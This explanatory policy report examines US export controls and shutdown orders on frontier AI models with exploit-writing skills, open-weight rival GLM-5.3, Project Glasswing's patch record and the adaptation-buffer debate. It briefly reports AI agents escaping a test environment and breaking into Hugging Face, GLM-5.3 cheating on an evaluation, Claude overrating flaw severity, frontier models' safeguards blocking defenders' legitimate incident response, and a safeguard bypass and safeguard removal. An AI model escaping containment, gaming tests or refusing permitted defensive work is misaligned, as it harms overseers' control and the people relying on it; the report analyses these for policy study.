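CNA reports that officials and the six companies set deadlines at their meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee will aim to meet by then to review compliance. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group that Trump created in October, has 120 days, until about the beginning of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

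Congress could replace these arrangements with law. In late October it was considering the FRONTIER Act, whose provisions include internal risk management and independent evaluation. The government's strongest power over a released model is still the one it used in June, though nobody has established whether that use was lawful.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends a question to Fable, the weights stay on a server and only an answer crosses the border. In his letter, Lutnick treated this as an export of the model, and the same exchange with a foreigner in Chicago as a deemed export.

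BIS's past statements are the main obstacle to that reading. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and in 2016 the bureau said that potential access alone is not a release. Mayer Brown also points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the user received no underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

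Commerce could answer that AI differs from ordinary cloud software because distillation lets a rival gradually extract the technology from Fable's answers. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing those answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the original source code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. If the rules disregard the possibility of laborious copying from object code, it is hard to see why they should treat a chatbot's answers differently.

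The argument for controlling particular outputs is stronger. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Rozenshtein thinks some answers about cyberattacks could meet this definition. Such an answer is clearly released, because the user receives it. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To justify a ban on every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that the filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

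The letter's geographical reach is also hard to defend. One of the provisions it cited concerns military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick used that provision to restrict users from every country, allies included.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to technology on its lists. Opponents of the letter take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill doesn't prove that, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, but it is consistent with BIS's earlier opinions. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers the question unsettled and doubts that a system designed to control things can govern access to capabilities.

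Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under several statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, before the court ruled on the main question.

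### What a company is owed before a shutdown

The law gives a company few protections against this kind of letter. BIS does not have to consult the public first. Kessler said it also does not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the general statute that lets people challenge federal agencies in court, so a company is left with narrower arguments, such as that the agency had no authority at all.

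The provision on emerging technologies that Lutnick cited may require more. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute sets out for such controls. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would be enough to end the restriction.

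Officials have good reasons to want speed and some secrecy. A months-long consultation would leave the model exposed, and publishing a working bypass would help attackers. Neither reason justifies withholding the details from the developer, which needs them to repair the safeguards. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics and the government described the bypass only verbally.

A fairer process could still be fast. Commerce could suspend access for a short, fixed period and show the developer the evidence in confidence. To extend the suspension, it would have to justify doing so to an independent reviewer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also publish a general control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models BIS is concerned about.

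To apply the thresholds, the government would need a way to judge each bypass. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring bypasses on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. These companies have an interest in keeping their models on sale, so the government would want to set the passing scores itself.

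Anthropic does not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wants Congress to create that power by statute, with clear standards. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

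### Three models, three degrees of control

The government's practical power depends heavily on where the weights are:

| Power | US closed model, such as Claude Fable 5.2 | US open-weight model, such as Amazon's Ergo | Chinese open-weight model already downloaded, such as GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licence or letter | Can stop exports of the weights, and foreign use if that counts as an export | Might delay publication, but cannot recall copies | No control over existing copies |
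| Voluntary US review | Early access, if the developer agrees | Early access, but only before publication | None |
| EU market powers | Can withdraw the service from the EU | Can stop companies offering it in the EU, but cannot erase copies | Can stop companies offering it in the EU, but cannot erase copies |
| Chip controls | Slow foreign rivals that try to match it | Limit how many people in restricted countries can run it | Limit large-scale use in restricted countries and slow the developer's next model |

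The US government can cut off access to an American closed model within hours by sending the developer a letter. This can work even if the letter's legal basis is doubtful, because a company that ignores it risks prosecution while it waits for a judge to rule. Export law does not restrict Americans' own use. Americans lost access to Fable in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. As developers verify more of their customers' identities, a future order could cut off users abroad without cutting off Americans.

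The US government has more power to restrict an American open-weight model before its weights are published than after. Before publication, the Commerce Department could try to require an export licence, since posting weights online makes them available everywhere. The developer might argue that this violates freedom of speech. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein made that argument about encryption code in the 1990s, and a panel of appeal judges agreed with him by two votes to one in 1999. But their court withdrew the decision for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules. It is uncertain whether the argument would succeed for model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person wrote. After publication the question hardly matters, because the export rules exclude software that is freely available to the public, and the government could not recover all the copies.

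Once a Chinese model has been downloaded, US officials have no developer they can order to switch it off. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its export blacklist, which restricts what American companies can sell to it. Z.ai later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Officials could try to use a 2019 emergency order, which Harvard Law Review describes as designed for technology coming into the country, to stop American cloud companies from hosting such models. The statute behind that order protects "informational materials", and a company could argue that published weights qualify. Even a ban that survived in court would mostly bind businesses that American regulators can find. Someone in another country with a copy and enough chips could keep using the model.

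## Whether being first gives control over who uses a capability

Less than five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Anthropic was, as far as the public knew, the only company with a model that could write exploits that well, and it decided who could use that model. The argument that being first gives a developer this kind of control has four premises:

1. The advance puts its developer well ahead.
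2. No rival matches it for some months.
3. The developer can hold the capability back, and nobody overrides that choice.
4. What people do in the meantime has lasting effects.

If all four are true, the developer's early decisions still matter after others have caught up.

If an advance is small, rivals already have something nearly as good, so its developer has little control over who uses the capability. But even an advance that is exactly on trend can give its developer control if every rival is slow to match it.

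If a rival catches up immediately, the developer controls its own model but not the capability, because people it turns away can go to the rival. The rival's access policy then matters as much as its speed. Access stays limited if the rival admits only vetted customers, but everyone gets the capability if the rival publishes its weights.

If the developer cannot hold the capability back, someone else decides who benefits from the head start. A thief could copy the weights, or a government could order the model shut down, as the Commerce Department did in June. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) describes how that order created an opening for Chinese rivals. A developer can also lose control of the model itself. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on exploit development escaped their test environment and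 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

If nothing lasting happens in the meantime, the developer has only postponed the capability's spread. For example, a hospital that gets five extra months but repairs nothing is just as vulnerable afterward.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview is a good test of the argument because it was probably a real jump in exploit development, about seven months ahead of trend, and Anthropic restricted access to it from the first day.

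| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives selected defenders access to Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to approved organisations | 63 |
| 26 June | OpenAI gives about 20 customers GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and gives it to selected partners | 129 |
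| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | About 143 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | 163 |

Anthropic's lead over closed rivals lasted between two and eleven weeks, depending on the skill. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, which AISI saw as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. By that measure, Anthropic's lead lasted 16 days. Its lead in reliability lasted longer. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the stronger version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2.

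Anthropic's lead was much larger in writing exploits. With occasional hints from the testers, Mythos Preview gained full control on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 2, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. But the Mythos Preview test cost about $36,400 and the GPT-5.5 test about $3,100. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI could have narrowed the gap by spending more on computing. That is possible, but these results do not show how much twelve times the budget would have helped.

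OpenAI caught up in late June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on 23 June that a new version of GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. GPT-5.6 then passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. But OpenAI also reserved its strongest cyber tools for vetted users, so the capability stayed scarce. Anthropic could no longer decide alone who used it, because a security firm it turned down could now apply to OpenAI.

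Open-weight developers took longer to catch up. GLM-5.3 was announced 129 days after Mythos Preview, and its weights were released after about 143 days, or 4.7 months. That is near the low end of the four to seven months that AISI had measured for earlier models, although AISI had not assumed that open-weight developers would match April's jumps as quickly. Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach this level within six to twelve months. In July, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits, which was probably true at the time but was out of date within weeks.

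Z.ai moved quickly because it built on an existing model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company gave GLM-5.2 further post-training on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. The announcement came 59 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights. In Z.ai's tests, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, although the company had mainly been trying to improve the model's ability to find flaws, not exploit them. A rival with a good enough base model may therefore need only a couple of months of post-training to catch up, and outsiders may get little warning.

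### How close GLM-5.3 came

Several groups compared GLM-5.3 with the leading closed models:

| Measure | GLM-5.3 | Comparison | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench, in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 | Anthropic |
| Full control of a program, in Anthropic's internal test | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
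| CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| Combined cyber benchmarks | About 4 months behind | Best US models | CAISI |
| Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months behind | Best closed models | Epoch AI |

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results. On ExploitBench, the difference between 50 and 56 successes is too small to mean much, because a model that succeeds 13% of the time would typically vary by about seven successes from one set of 410 attempts to the next. The internal test used only 100 tasks, so the difference between 4% and 6% could also be chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of those tasks, which is more informative.

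Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would benefit if governments restricted open-weight models, which gives it a motive to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But it also has a motive to understate how close Z.ai came, so that its own models look better than a cheaper rival's. Z.ai's figures need the same caution, because nobody had independently verified them when it announced them, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

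In an assessment separate from both companies' tests, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the best American models, including those available only to vetted users. Four months before GLM-5.3's announcement was mid-April, between the launches of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Barry's estimate of six to seven months goes back to about February, before either model came out. If he is right, GLM-5.3 had not yet matched Mythos Preview's overall cyber skills.

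Both results may be sound, because they measure different skills. Anthropic's comparison covers short tasks in which a model exploits a flaw, while Epoch's index also includes long simulated attacks on networks, where open-weight models have tended to do worse. In a test by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though the model may have relied partly on code it had memorised. GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits, but probably not at carrying out a whole attack.

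Anthropic's researchers also tested GLM-5.3 on software without a known flaw to start from. In one session, the model worked for about a day, found several new flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. The researcher spent less than an hour on the session. This shows that the model is useful to a skilled person, but it doesn't show how much a beginner could do with it.

GLM-5.3 refuses openly malicious requests, but Fasano and colleagues point out that users can remove its safeguards, as they can with any downloadable model. By September, an attacker whom Anthropic had refused in April could use a model with similar exploit skills and no safeguards, if he could get the hardware to run it.

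### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai briefly controlled who could use its model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security measures, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that verified users could get the most sensitive functions through a trusted-access programme. Z.ai's restriction ended when it released the weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic require vetting for as long as they offer their least restricted models.

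The two-week delay lengthened the head start over open weights by about 11%, from 129 days to 143. Maintainers also took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found with Mythos Preview. A partner that found a flaw on the first day could therefore have had a fix by the last, but it would rarely have had time to get that fix onto its customers' machines.

The restriction also had a gap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, when it had not yet published those of the main model. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, including one in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's time, and the model usage cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

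On 17 August Greg Brockman of OpenAI warned that open-weight models with such skills would make attacks much more common, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had any say in what Z.ai released. Being first had let Anthropic decide who could use Mythos Preview, but that control did not extend to the next model with the same skill.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic started Project Glasswing to let defenders repair important software before a similar model became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which covers results up to 22 May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws in the first month that they or the model rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were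 finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Repairs there went much more slowly:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
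| Patched | 75 |

The counts of reports and patches include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked at maintainers' request. The 75 patches covered 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported and about 1% of the possible serious flaws Mythos Preview had flagged. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 patches from 1,596 reports, or 6%.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the low number. Many maintainers were still within the 90 days they normally get to prepare a fix, some patches go unannounced, and the people doing this work were overloaded. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had set aside $100 million in credits for using the model, compared with $4 million in donations to groups that support open-source software. Most of the money was therefore for finding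 flaws, even though there were too few people to fix them. In June Anthropic said it would shift its support towards disclosure and repair.

Nearly five months into Glasswing, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported in May, but few more repairs had appeared in the public record. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Anthropic counted 26,153 findings and listed 2,736 of them in its public ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, or 1.6% of the findings, but Garrity could not reconcile that figure with the ledger. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he took the numbers from Anthropic's own pages.

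He also found that Claude overrated the flaws. Of those that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. His doubts about whether the findings were real are less convincing. He points out that the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones, but withdrawn and duplicate findings made up only 9% of the ledger, and another 2,096 reports had gone to maintainers without a confirmed fix.

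These low figures cover only open-source software. The partners seem to have repaired their own products faster, and one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. The low count can also understate the importance of the open-source repairs. One of them fixed a flaw in wolfSSL, which billions of devices use for encrypted connections. The flaw could have let an attacker create a convincing copy of a bank's website.

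Installed patches protect users from GLM-5.3 as well as from Mythos, so the head start had lasting but very uneven effects. Firefox users benefited a lot, while maintainers of small projects may have received only a backlog of reports. Thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, and other people can find them too. In 18 cases in the ledger, someone had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

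Patching can also help attackers who arrive later, because each patch gives them a fix to study. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed this with GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits. Defenders therefore benefit fully only if users install updates quickly.

### Whether the head start was the reason

The number of reported flaws rose sharply while Anthropic controlled access. Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity flaws across 21 well-known organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But spending on the search for flaws also rose, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones.

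The results from curl, a data-transfer program, support the same conclusion. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview worked at a more advanced level than earlier AI tools. AISLE had claimed that small open models could recognise some of the same flaws as Mythos Preview. In June, according to Axios, it said its own system was outperforming Mythos in several tests. This evidence is limited because curl had few flaws left to find and AISLE sells a competing product. It is also easier to recognise a flaw in a piece of code that someone has picked out than to find it among millions of lines.

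The security expert Bruce Schneier is harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and he considers it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws it found and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but its secrecy prevented outsiders from checking how many of its findings required Mythos Preview.

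Anthropic's own update contains some of the strongest evidence that they did not. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. Mythos Preview had led to less than a twentieth as many open-source patches by then. The customers were faster because they could repair the code themselves, without waiting for a volunteer to check a stranger's report, and this mattered more than which model had found the flaw.

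The restricted release of Mythos Preview may still have helped in two ways, by keeping a model that can write exploits away from attackers and by drawing attention and money to repairs. Only the first required a head start, because Anthropic could have funded a large repair campaign that used its public models. To separate the effects, someone would have to give an older model the same code, tools and budget, and compare the confirmed flaws it finds with those Mythos Preview found.

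### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". For a limited time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She thinks delay is useful but cannot prevent capabilities from spreading.

She distinguishes between two possible policy targets. A frontier target is the most advanced system at any given time, which keeps getting more expensive to build. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. The cost of achieving it falls every year, so more and more people can afford it. This distinction matters for defenders. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 in August, but that gap didn't protect anyone whose systems had a flaw that Mythos Preview could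 have exploited in April.

Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective each year.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread, for example by keeping a new model closed for some months. Forecasters can lengthen it by identifying a dangerous ability earlier, so that defenders can start preparing sooner. Toner's buffer starts when a capability is clearly foreseeable, which can be before anyone has it. If defenders had been confident in January 2026 that a model like Mythos Preview was coming, they would have had about three more months, far more than Z.ai's delay provided.

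The preparations need not involve AI. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning the recovery from a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as illustrations because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that adaptation is needed alongside measures that limit what AI systems can do.

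How much a buffer helps depends on how fast people act. Suppose a fix comes out two weeks after Mythos Preview, and hospitals install updates once a year, on dates spread evenly through the year. About 35% would have installed it before Z.ai published the weights. Without Z.ai's delay the figure would have been 32%, and with a full-year buffer it would have been 96%. A browser that updates itself within a week would have the fix in time in all three cases. Getting slow organisations to update every month would help them more than any delay a developer has so far agreed to.

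### Stronger limits or earlier openness

Supporters of non-proliferation think a buffer is not enough. As Toner summarizes their reasoning, advanced AI may help terrorists attack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons, some terrorists will try, society cannot reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions of people. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang therefore propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into the models. Toner accepts this reasoning but not the conclusion that only a strict regime of this kind can manage the danger.

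The case for stricter limits is strongest where adaptation takes years. A browser maker can issue a patch in days, but a country may need a decade to build the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Limits that gave it an extra year could then save many lives, even if they only delayed the capability's spread. Governments could start by monitoring the few organisations that can train a model like GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, rather than everyone who owns a computer.

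That would still have required China's cooperation, since Z.ai made the decision and no American law applied to it. It would also have become harder each year as costs fell. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear non-proliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. It adds that non-proliferation worked as well as it did because weapons need enriched uranium. A July column in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a Mythos-level model on every desk.

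The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Toner has found that many people who call for non-proliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders time, which is close to her own position. She and they would still disagree about how much intrusion a longer delay would justify.

Others, including Hugging Face head Clem Delangue, argue that powerful models should be open early. When Hugging Face was attacked in July, its staff tried to use American frontier models to investigate, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, so they used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reports. Delangue argues that the systems that stopped this attack could stop millions more. Early access would also have helped the many defenders whom Glasswing left out, and thousands of people can easily divide up a search for flaws.

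Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks, considers Delangue's claim overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities, because hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. The Hugging Face case also gives only limited support for openness. It shows that defenders need a model that will answer them, but GLM-5.2 was poor at writing exploits, so the case does not show that everyone needs a model as good at attacking as Mythos.

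If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, independent researchers would have had the best tool almost five months earlier. Attackers would have had it too, before Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws and before most other users of that software had a fix to install. For cyberattacks, a short delay with much wider access for defenders seems better than either releasing a model immediately or trying to restrict it permanently. The small number of people who could make repairs was a bigger weakness of the Glasswing period than its length.

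Toner does not promise that a buffer will be long enough. Several dangerous abilities could arrive at once, or critical infrastructure could prove too hard to repair in time. Someone could also find a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. In that case, no developer would have a head start, and defenders would have only the preparations they had already made.
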